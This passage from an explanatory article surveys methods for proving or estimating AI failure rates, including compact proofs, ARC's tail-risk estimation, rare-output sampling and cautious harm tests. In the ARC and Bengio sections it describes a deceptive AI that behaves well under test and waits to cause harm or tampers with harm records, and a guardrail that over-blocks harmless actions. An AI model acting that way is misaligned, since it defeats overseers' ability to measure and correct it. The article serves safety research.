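Mitra's group has used the method to prove the safety of systems that keep cars in their lanes and systems that land aircraft. At the time of the article, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing was planning a test on an experimental aeroplane. These tasks are much narrower than driving through a city, where a contract would have to cover pedestrians, signs and temporary road layouts as well as distances.

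Dividing the problem this way reduces the testing needed. Perception errors are far more common than deaths, so testers can measure them with much less driving, and a change to the control software doesn't invalidate the perception tests. But the final guarantee is only as strong as the statistical part. If a network may violate its contract on 1 image in 1,000 and processes ten images a second, the proof could fail to cover the car once every 100 seconds on average.

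Most single errors would do no harm, since the next image would correct them. Long runs of errors are the danger, for example when fog affects every image for a minute. Bounding the rate of such runs requires many separate drives, because thousands of images from one foggy road are not independent. Bensalem and colleagues treat extending a guarantee from one component to the whole system as an open research problem.

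### "Modulo assumptions"

People can easily overlook these conditions, as an exchange on an online AI safety forum shows. In an essay, one writer used RSS as an example of provable safety and claimed that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A critic replied that the road might be more slippery than the car estimated, that the car might misread the road layout, and that real pedestrians don't follow RSS. The writer answered that the claim was meant to be about causing accidents, and changed "have" to "cause".

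Another participant argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a system would need a correct estimate of its uncertainty about things it has never encountered. For example, people keep inventing new ways of getting around, and their movements are hard to predict. The participant suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" roughly means "apart from", and proposed measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. The author liked the idea and renamed the essay.

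The new name is more accurate, but researchers can shrink only the assumptions they have noticed. The same participant therefore recommended watching for anomalies and near misses after release and changing the design in response. California's regulators did something similar when they acted on the construction-zone incidents before anyone was hurt.

A third participant doubted that a simple, verified program could supervise a learned driving system. They argued that the program would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove were safe. The essay's author replied that most of the RSS rules need only simple checks of speed and distance. That is true of the rule for following another car, but the 79-metre gap shows that even this provable rule can be hard to use in ordinary traffic.

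## Deriving error rates from a network's weights

The proofs about self-driving cars rely on testing for the error rate of the neural network that interprets the camera images. But a network's weights determine everything it does, so anyone who has them could in principle calculate how often it fails. Two linked lines of research attempt this. One produces full proofs, so far only for very small networks. The other, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replaces proofs with less certain estimates that might one day work on large networks. ARC also funded the first of the full proofs.

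### Checking all 16.8 million inputs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. In the main experiment, each network had a single layer and was given four numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 of these networks, each from a different random seed. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs.

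The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the mistakes. A computer can do this here because there are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The resulting error rate is exact and, unlike the compression bound for a fine-tuned language model, has no failure probability δ, because it doesn't depend on a sample. The only assumption is that every input is equally likely, and the researchers chose that distribution themselves.

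This approach quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than a billion billion possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and real prompts are often much longer.

### Shorter proofs from the network's structure

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks do the task. This kind of reverse engineering is called mechanistic interpretability. A transformer "attends" to its inputs by taking a weighted average of them. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight in the average by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies the dominant number into its answer. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

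This knowledge removes most of the checking. For the input 12, 7, 40, 25, the right answer is 40, and the network produces its answer at the position of the last number, 25. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right whenever 40 and 25 appear with only copies of 12, and whenever they appear with only copies of 7, it is also right when both 12 and 7 appear. Roughly, the network averages the effects of 12 and 7, so together they can't interfere more than the worse one would alone. The proof therefore has to check only combinations of three numbers, however long the input is, assuming the worst order for each.

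Proofs can be made shorter still by considering only pairs of numbers. This requires analysing parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about each, though these worst cases may be impossible to combine. For example, one part may do most damage when the largest number in the input is 10 and another when it is 60, but the largest number can't be both. Separating each part's average effect from its variation reduces this pessimism, and doubled the proved accuracy.

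| Proof | Computing operations | Proved accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, best version | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs of numbers, crudest approximation | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies: the first two in the table and 100 variants of the pairs method. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Switching from every input to combinations of three numbers cuts computation by a factor of 4 million and loosens the bound by less than 5 percentage points. Switching from combinations of three to pairs cuts computation by only another factor of 16 and loosens the bound by another 25 points.

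The looseness also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. The rule that larger numbers get more weight is only an approximation, and it fitted some of the 151 networks better than others. Where it fitted better, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds. A proof can therefore test an explanation, since a wrong or incomplete one leads to a worse bound.

However, the short proofs, like the compression bound, measure accuracy less precisely than a random test. A test on 10,000 inputs has a margin of 1.2 percentage points, while the three-number proof guarantees an accuracy 4.6 points below the true one. The proof's guarantee is certain, unlike the test result, but it allows a failure rate nearly 60 times the real one. This is a serious weakness because the method's main attraction is that it might cover failures too rare for testing to find.

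### Small errors that add up

The biggest obstacle to proofs for larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Any explanation of a network leaves out small effects that follow no pattern anyone can describe. In practice these effects mostly cancel. Ten thousand random errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 100. A proof that can't show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 10,000.

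The researchers had this problem even with a one-layer network. The calculation that sets the attention weights multiplies several matrices together. Simplifying the final product introduced only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proved accuracy worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why the errors stay small. If so, the problem will get worse with every layer, however well the rest of the network is explained.

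Follow-up work has stayed with small mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two rearrangements done in a row. Its explanation of these networks gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier ones did, which the researchers take as evidence that it is better. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examined networks that do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had explained most of how these networks work, but they either treated one type of layer as a black box or described it by listing its response to every input, which is no shorter than checking every input.

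*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a survey of ways to judge such work, therefore presents compact proofs as a method for grading explanations. People have so far written the proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck for larger models. It proposes building the proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoders that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used. Automation could produce longer and more detailed proofs, but it would still have to deal with errors that have no describable structure.

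### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around the noise is to assume that unexplained errors are typical instead of as bad as possible. This gives an estimate instead of a proof. ARC has made this approach its main research programme.

Tests and red teams, which are groups that try to provoke failures, can count only the failures they find, so they can miss rare harms. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the most worrying case as a deceptive system that behaves well whenever it suspects it is in training and waits for a real opportunity to cause harm. Even this system would occasionally misjudge its situation, but if it did so on one in a trillion inputs, no test would catch it. A harmless system would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by accident, so its rate would be far lower. An estimate derived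 from the weights could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still distinguish the two systems.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how developers could use the estimates. They would build a detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, search for the kinds of input most likely to trigger it, and train the model to reduce the estimated probability. Ordinary sampling doesn't work for this when failures are very rare, because every estimate is zero and training has nothing to reduce.

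ARC illustrates the alternative with a detector that sounds the alarm only when three conditions hold at once, each of which holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three rates separately takes roughly 3 million samples, while observing all three conditions together would take about 10¹⁸. Three million is on the low side, since a million samples have a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million event, but even 300 million would be far fewer than 10¹⁸.

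### When the conditions are not independent

The calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent, but the 3 million samples provide almost no evidence for this. If the conditions always occur together, the true rate is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. By the 3/n rule, 3 million samples without a catastrophe show only that the rate is below about one in a million, so the case for any lower rate depends entirely on the analysis of the network.

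A much weaker link between the conditions would make the estimate nearly as wrong. Suppose that when the first condition holds, the other two also hold one time in a thousand. The true rate is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate, and testers would need about a billion samples to see one case. A system that sometimes decides to cause harm would create this kind of link, because one decision could bring about all three conditions.

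ARC gives its own example of how an independence assumption can fail. The first layer of a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, then passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer calculates the function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. A method that analyses one layer at a time, and can't simplify the function, treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates that the output is 1 half the time. ARC therefore considers strict layer-by-layer analysis fundamentally flawed, and hopes to find methods that detect when two layers do the same calculation.

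### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC stated its hopes as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. One way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is then the variance of the outputs divided by N. ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, using only the weights and a suitable explanation of their structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and it doesn't have to be understandable to people.

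The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which means that it never assumes that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose its analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its estimate for only those 100 inputs, so with 2ⁿ possible inputs the new average is 100/2ⁿ. It can raise the estimate further only if the network's structure justifies doing so. This restriction is deliberate, since a deceptive system would behave well on exactly the inputs that people try.

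ARC supports the conjecture by arguing that large deviations from a sensible default guess must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49 per cent of inputs when a simple analysis suggests 50. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. But if only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can get the exact answer with less work by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

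The conjecture as first stated had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC's current version therefore requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Nobody can prove or refute this version in full generality, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. It is also very ambitious. As ARC's researchers acknowledge, it implies that you could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

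Even a proof of the basic version would have little practical use, because an explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. ARC therefore also proposes a stronger version, in which a second program tracks the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, using about as much computation as the training itself. The estimator would have to use this explanation without checking it. Its estimates would be accurate on average over the randomness of training, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound for one particular network.

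### Results for untrained networks

The conjecture has had its clearest success with random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The weights and inputs are random. The task is to estimate the network's average output from its weights, without running it.

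For the first layer this is easy. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. The inputs follow a bell curve, so the total does too, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ that can be calculated directly from the weights. The usual activation function, ReLU, then replaces negative totals with zero. The average after this step is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

In later layers the totals no longer follow an exact bell curve, and different neurons' totals are related. The method tracks both effects with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means, variances and covariances and continues with measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. In a wide random network, every neuron adds up so many small contributions that the departures are slight, and a few orders of cumulants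 are enough. The method fails unless it also corrects for cases where the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, because these terms don't shrink as the network gets wider.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a given accuracy, sampling takes time proportional to the square of the network's width, while their best method takes time proportional to the width. For a network a thousand neurons wide, their method is therefore about a thousand times faster, up to constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a fairly demanding accuracy target. It covers the average error over all random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular one.

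In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, the researchers compared their estimates with averages over 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, their best methods had about one-thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same number of computing operations. With four, the error was generally 10 to 100 times smaller, and in some cases the method matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count operations rather than running time, and the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has yet optimised the software.

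The results for rare events matter more for safety. The researchers changed the last step of the network so that its output showed whether a value exceeded a high threshold. With 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. With roughly the same computation, the new method had a typical error of less than 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower. It outperformed the other methods tested until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower.

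### What trained networks would require

All of these results are for untrained networks, so they provide no failure rate for any AI system in use. In a random network, rare outputs are the extremes of a smooth distribution, and the middle of the distribution gives a good idea of its ends. Training matters because it can add a response to a specific input, such as one exact phrase, that barely changes averages and variances.

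ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts random, and training changes it in small steps. The missing inductive step is a method that updates the estimate after each training step by noting which unusual departures from the bell curve have become important. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

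Watching the training may be necessary. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. Studying the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would reveal no more than testing it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 essay by an ARC researcher, gives this as the reason for recording structure while training creates it. It also says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

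Real inputs are also a difficulty, because the method for random networks starts from an exact formula for the inputs, and no such formula exists for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn the pattern of questions from samples, because training may have shaped the model's weights to fool its testers, while nothing has shaped the questions to do so. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers do design their questions to cause failures. A deceptive system could also fail only on an input that its testers can't produce, such as the solution to a puzzle that nobody has solved yet. An estimate that assigns this input zero probability would miss the danger even if the analysis of the network were perfect.

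### Guided sampling in real language models

Developers today have to run a trained language model to estimate its error rate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that plain sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the estimate is zero in both cases. Several methods published in 2026 steer the sampling towards rare outputs and then correct for the steering.

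The most direct way is importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. Suppose 10 per cent of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of these is 100,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original. The original's rate is then 10 per cent divided by 100,000, or one in a million, and a few hundred answers from the unsafe version are enough to estimate it. In practice the ratio differs between answers, so each answer gets its own weight. The estimate becomes unreliable if the unsafe version rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original gives.

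*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling only from the original model. The method starts many answers at once, pauses at intervals to copy those that look most likely to end badly, and continues each copy separately. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 half-finished answers look suspicious. Together they represent 1 per cent of the probability. The method replaces them with 500 copies, each representing 0.002 per cent, and thins out the other 990 to make room. If 50 of the 500 copies turn out harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimate is 50 × 0.002 per cent, or 1 in 1,000.

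Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from physics. They cut a finished text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change by a rule that favours the rare property. They used this to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples require, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could. Many of the rare texts consist of one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model assigns them a surprisingly high probability.

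*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event, that a model given random input ranks one particular token as its top choice for the next token. The method splits this tiny probability into a chain of larger ones, just as nine successive chances of 1 in 10 multiply to 1 in a billion. It searches the network's internal activations instead of texts, because activations can be adjusted in small steps.

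### What guided sampling guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased (its average over many runs equals the true probability) however they group the half-finished answers. But a single run of an unbiased estimator can still be far off. Plain sampling, for example, is also unbiased, but with 1,000 samples and a true rate of one in a million, it gives zero in about 999 runs out of 1,000 and an estimate at least a thousand times too high in the rest. Liu and colleagues also derive the size of their estimator's random error, but only in the limit of very many samples.

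One of their tests shows how much difference this makes. A story-writing model with 33 million parameters continued a fixed opening, and the rare event was a toxic story. Its true probability was about 1.24 in 100,000, and each run used 14,336 samples. The table shows the average estimate, the typical variation between runs, and how many plain samples each guided sample was worth. For plain sampling and the two rival methods, the values in the last column come from applying the paper's formula to the published figures.

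| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Variation between runs (per 100,000) | Value of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Importance sampling from an unsafe version | 1.67 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Twisted SMC, which trains a guide for the sampling | 1.37 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouping by toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouping first by internal activity | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

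The best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and the others were less efficient. Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself. Their averages over about 40 runs look accurate, but a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The clearest benefit is that only about 3 per cent of its runs gave zero, while 84 per cent would with plain sampling on the same budget. The true value is also uncertain, because it comes from about a million plain samples that contained only about 13 toxic stories.

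Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model from Meta, on requests for harmful content. The best version of the new method came within 14 to 26 per cent of the reference rates, closer than its rivals. But these rates ranged from 0.25 to 3.8 per cent, which plain sampling can measure well. For the disinformation request, which had a rate of 2.6 per cent, 1,024 plain samples would give a standard error of about half a percentage point, the same as the new method's variation between runs.

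Weighted sampling does have an advantage when the definition of a failure changes. In another test, the researchers lowered the threshold for toxicity after collecting the samples, which made failures about seven times as common. All three weighted ensembles guided by internal activity estimated the new rate to within about 2 per cent. The rival methods, which had concentrated on failures under the original definition, gave estimates roughly 60 per cent too low.

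The guarantees for the other methods also have gaps. Dorman and colleagues give confidence intervals, but warn that these need careful interpretation. Some estimates for the rarest texts changed by almost 100% when they doubled the length of the runs, so those estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method would be unbiased if they knew the true distribution of the network's internal activations, but they have to fit an approximate one, and a poor fit causes some of their largest underestimates.

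Parulekar and Liu tested models with one, two and four layers, on probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Older methods that search for triggering texts often found none for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. Another older method, which recombines parts of the network's activity as if they were independent, tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Their splitting method was less biased but more erratic from one token to the next. Which method is best depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety auditor might, the method that overestimates did better than the splitting method.

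Each of these estimates except Parulekar and Liu's is for a single fixed prompt. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining them with the approach of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, which extrapolates from a small set of test prompts to the much larger number that users send. Doing so adds the assumption that the worst prompts in use follow the pattern of the worst ones in the test.

For harmful content, the estimates also depend on a second model that scores the answers, and its mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. If 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful and the scorer wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flagged answers are false alarms, so guided sampling will mostly find the scorer's mistakes.

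## Idealised learners with a bounded number of mistakes

Most of the proofs so far cover a system that has finished learning, and they stop applying when the cases change. For a system that keeps learning after release, it is possible instead to prove a limit on the total number of mistakes it will ever make. The simplest version of this guarantee takes a few lines to prove and holds for any sequence of cases.

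### Nineteen mistakes on any sequence of cases

Suppose a filter has to label messages as dangerous or harmless, and one of N known rules always gives the right label, but nobody knows which. For each message, the filter applies all the remaining rules and chooses the label that most of them give. It then receives the right label and discards every rule that got the message wrong.

Whenever the filter makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, so it discards at least half of them. After m mistakes, at most N/2ᵐ rules remain. The right rule never errs, so at least one rule always remains. Therefore N/2ᵐ ≥ 1, which gives

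m ≤ log₂ N.

With a million rules, the filter makes at most 19 mistakes, however many messages arrive. After 1.9 million messages, its error rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and the rate tends to zero as more arrive. If the rules start with unequal weights and the right rule has a share w of the total, the filter makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. With the weights used in compression bounds, this limit is roughly C mistakes when the right rule takes C bits to describe.

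The proof assumes that the right rule is on the list (realisability) and that the filter receives the right label after every decision. If no rule on the list is perfect, the filter may discard them all. A standard method called Hedge avoids this by reducing the weight of rules that err instead of discarding them. Its guarantee limits the regret, which is the number of extra mistakes compared with the best single rule. With a million rules and a million messages, the expected regret is at most about 2,600. If the best rule is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the filter may be wrong about 5.3 per cent of the time.

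### Why the limit survives a change of source

The proof doesn't depend on where the messages come from. They can switch to Welsh halfway through, or come from an attacker who knows how the filter works. A new kind of message may expose disagreements between rules that didn't matter before, but each mistake still removes at least half of the rules left on the list. An i.i.d. guarantee uses old cases to predict performance on new ones, whereas this filter learns from the new cases. Online recalibration of an abstention threshold withstands shifts in the data for the same reason.

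However, nobody can tell when the mistakes will happen. As Christiano points out in *Handling adversarial errors*, a learner can go a long time without learning some part of its task. This does no damage until that part comes up, which may be in the most important decision.

The limit also depends heavily on feedback. If a developer trains the filter for a month and then releases a frozen copy, there is no limit on the copy's mistakes. If people check a random 1 per cent of decisions, each mistake counted in the proof corresponds to about 100 bad decisions, so the limit of 19 becomes about 1,900 on average.

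Christiano gives a more extreme example, in which an AI system reports whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, people split the range in half, ask the system about both halves, pick one at random and repeat until they reach a single number they can check by hand. If the system is wrong about only one number, each check has a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding the error, so the system could easily give thousands of wrong answers before anyone corrects it.

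Christiano's preferred remedy is to design systems that can tolerate a few mistakes, even if they come at the worst possible moments. This suits low-stakes settings, where only the rate of errors matters.

### When a single mistake is too many

Limiting a learner to 19 mistakes does not make it safe if the first one could kill somebody. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A learner that can tell them apart only by trying one must risk getting low rewards forever.

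*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state from which the learner can never recover. Most proofs about learning by trial and error assume that there are no traps, or that the learner can start again after falling into one. Kosoy notes that the learning methods these proofs cover, when designed for sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep trying actions at random.

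A learner can avoid mistakes entirely if it can ask a person for the right label. Suppose the filter gives a label only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks. It never makes a mistake, because the right rule is always among the remaining rules. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the filter asks at most N − 1 questions.

| Rules on the list | Most mistakes, following the majority | Most questions, making no mistakes |
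|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 999 |
| 1 million | 19 | 999,999 |
| 1 billion | 29 | 999,999,999 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (every 100-bit description) | 100 | about 10³⁰ |

The worst case in the last column is easy to construct. One example is a list of one simple rule and 999,999 others that each differ from it on a single message. If the simple rule is right, the filter can eliminate each of the others only by asking about the message on which that rule differs. A filter that follows the majority would make at most one mistake on the same list.

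If all the rules are equally likely at the start, N is one divided by the prior probability of the right rule. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to N, while the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of N. Three more general methods, which allow rules that give probabilities instead of definite answers, have a similar problem.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

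In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an imitator, a program that learns to act like a person, called the demonstrator. The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and uses Bayes' rule to update these to posterior probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. A setting α determines how improbable a model must become before the imitator ignores it.

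The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any credible model assigns to it. Suppose that two models remain. One gives the demonstrator a 70 per cent probability of braking and a 30 per cent probability of steering, and the other gives 50 per cent for each. The imitator then brakes with probability 50 per cent and steers with probability 30 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent of the time, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

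If w is the prior probability of the true model, the true model always stays among the credible ones with probability at least 1 − α/w. If it does, Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's and that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The chance of asking also tends to zero. The proofs assume that the true model is on the list, but not that cases are i.i.d. or that the environment resets. The result about unlikely events also assumes that actions have the same effects whoever chooses them.

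For A possible actions, the limit on asking is

expected sum of (chance of asking)³ over all time ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because α has to be well below w, this limit grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. With 1,000 equally likely models, two actions and α = w/100, it is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the imitator could ask at every step for billions of billions of steps without exceeding it. The protection against unlikely events is just as weak. After 1,000 steps with the same settings, the theorem gives a limit below 100 per cent only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than 1/N, where N has over 100 million digits.

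The method performs far better in the paper's toy example than the theorem guarantees. An imitator recommends restaurants for a travel agency with three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly fail to match their tastes. The imitator has 531,441 models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, about 4 per cent of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left. The theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

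Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the limit can be improved, but suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision. If each decision rules out half of the models, the probability of the true one doubles each time, but it would hardly rise if each of the other models differed from the true one on only one occasion. They also accept that, in many settings, no list will contain a perfect model of a real person. They hope that if the best available model rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them either, but they have not proved this.

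### A learner that can outperform its adviser

An imitator can only become as good as the person it imitates, but Kosoy's learner aims for the highest long-term reward. It delegates a decision to an adviser when it isn't sure that its preferred action is safe. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have a chance above some small ε of choosing the best action. Even somebody who picks randomly among a few safe actions can meet these conditions.

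The learner starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the world and the adviser's habits. It picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the adviser. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, which creates a small risk of discarding the true one.

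Kosoy proves a limit on how much reward the learner loses compared with a perfect plan. As a fraction of the maximum reward, this limit is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the planning horizon. The number of delegations allowed is proportional to the fourth root. A horizon 10,000 times as long therefore reduces the limit on the loss by a factor of ten and allows ten times as many delegations.

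The guaranteed loss also grows slightly faster than N to the power of 1.5. If we ignore an unspecified constant and several smaller factors, it falls to 10 per cent at a horizon of about 10 billion steps with ten hypotheses, and about 10²² steps with 1,000.

The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Its guarantee depends on the number of hypotheses, so the learner can generalise to states it has never seen. In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, an online essay, Kosoy describes an extension in which the adviser may have a small chance of falling into a trap. One approach to more complex environments assumes that the adviser's actions never take the learner too far from the best path for it to return. A critic thinks this is usually impossible in the real world. A defender replies that most actions that look reasonable have no important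 irreversible consequences, so the assumption could be approximately true. This seems fair for everyday decisions, but the guarantee is most useful for the actions that do have such consequences.

### A test that refuses possibly harmful actions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that an AI system's actions must pass. The test uses a list of theories about the world, each with a posterior probability. It estimates the chance of harm using the most pessimistic theory that is still credible, and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

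Suppose a theory with a probability of 99 per cent predicts no harm from an action, while another with a probability of 1 per cent predicts an 80 per cent chance of harm. The probability-weighted average chance of harm is 0.8 per cent, which might be acceptable. The cautious test uses the 80 per cent figure and blocks the action, if the second theory still qualifies as credible.

If w is the prior probability of the true theory and the credibility setting α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every possible action,

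true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any credible theory.

The proof uses the same argument as Kotte's gambler, but replaces the gambler's money with one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. This number never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's probability always stays above δw, so the theory remains credible and the highest estimate among the credible theories is at least as high as the true one.

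The proof assumes only that the true theory is on the list, so the data need not be i.i.d. A second version, for i.i.d. data, uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, but it applies only after "enough" data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

This test can block harmless actions. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 1 in 20 million. A wrong theory can therefore block actions until the evidence favours the truth over it by about 20 million to one. If the theory differs from the truth only about actions that nobody has tried, that evidence may never arrive, in which case the test will keep blocking those actions. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

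### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features add to an arm's average payout, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold, set at about the average payout of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An agent that prefers high payouts plays for up to 25 rounds, and a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is too high.

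The experiment covered 10,000 games at each setting. A guardrail that knew the true theory almost eliminated explosions when the permitted risk was low enough. A permitted risk of 10 per cent per round was far too high, since 25 rounds at that risk end in an explosion 93 per cent of the time. A guardrail that averaged over the theories also prevented explosions when the permitted risk was low, though rewards were generally lower than with the guardrail that knew the true theory.

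The results for the cautious test depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, the test blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions but little reward, while with α close to 1 it blocked few arms and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95 per cent guarantee with 1,024 theories would require α below about 1 in 20,000, where the test blocks nearly every arm.

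Larger values of α looked better than they were. The test overestimated the risk more often than the theorem required, but mostly for fairly safe arms. For arms with a true 50 per cent chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk.

The list of theories also has to represent harm correctly. "Harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records, so collecting more data before then can't separate them. Bengio and colleagues point out that a sufficiently cautious test keeps both theories. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the test can block the first attempt to tamper.

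### Theories that nobody can list

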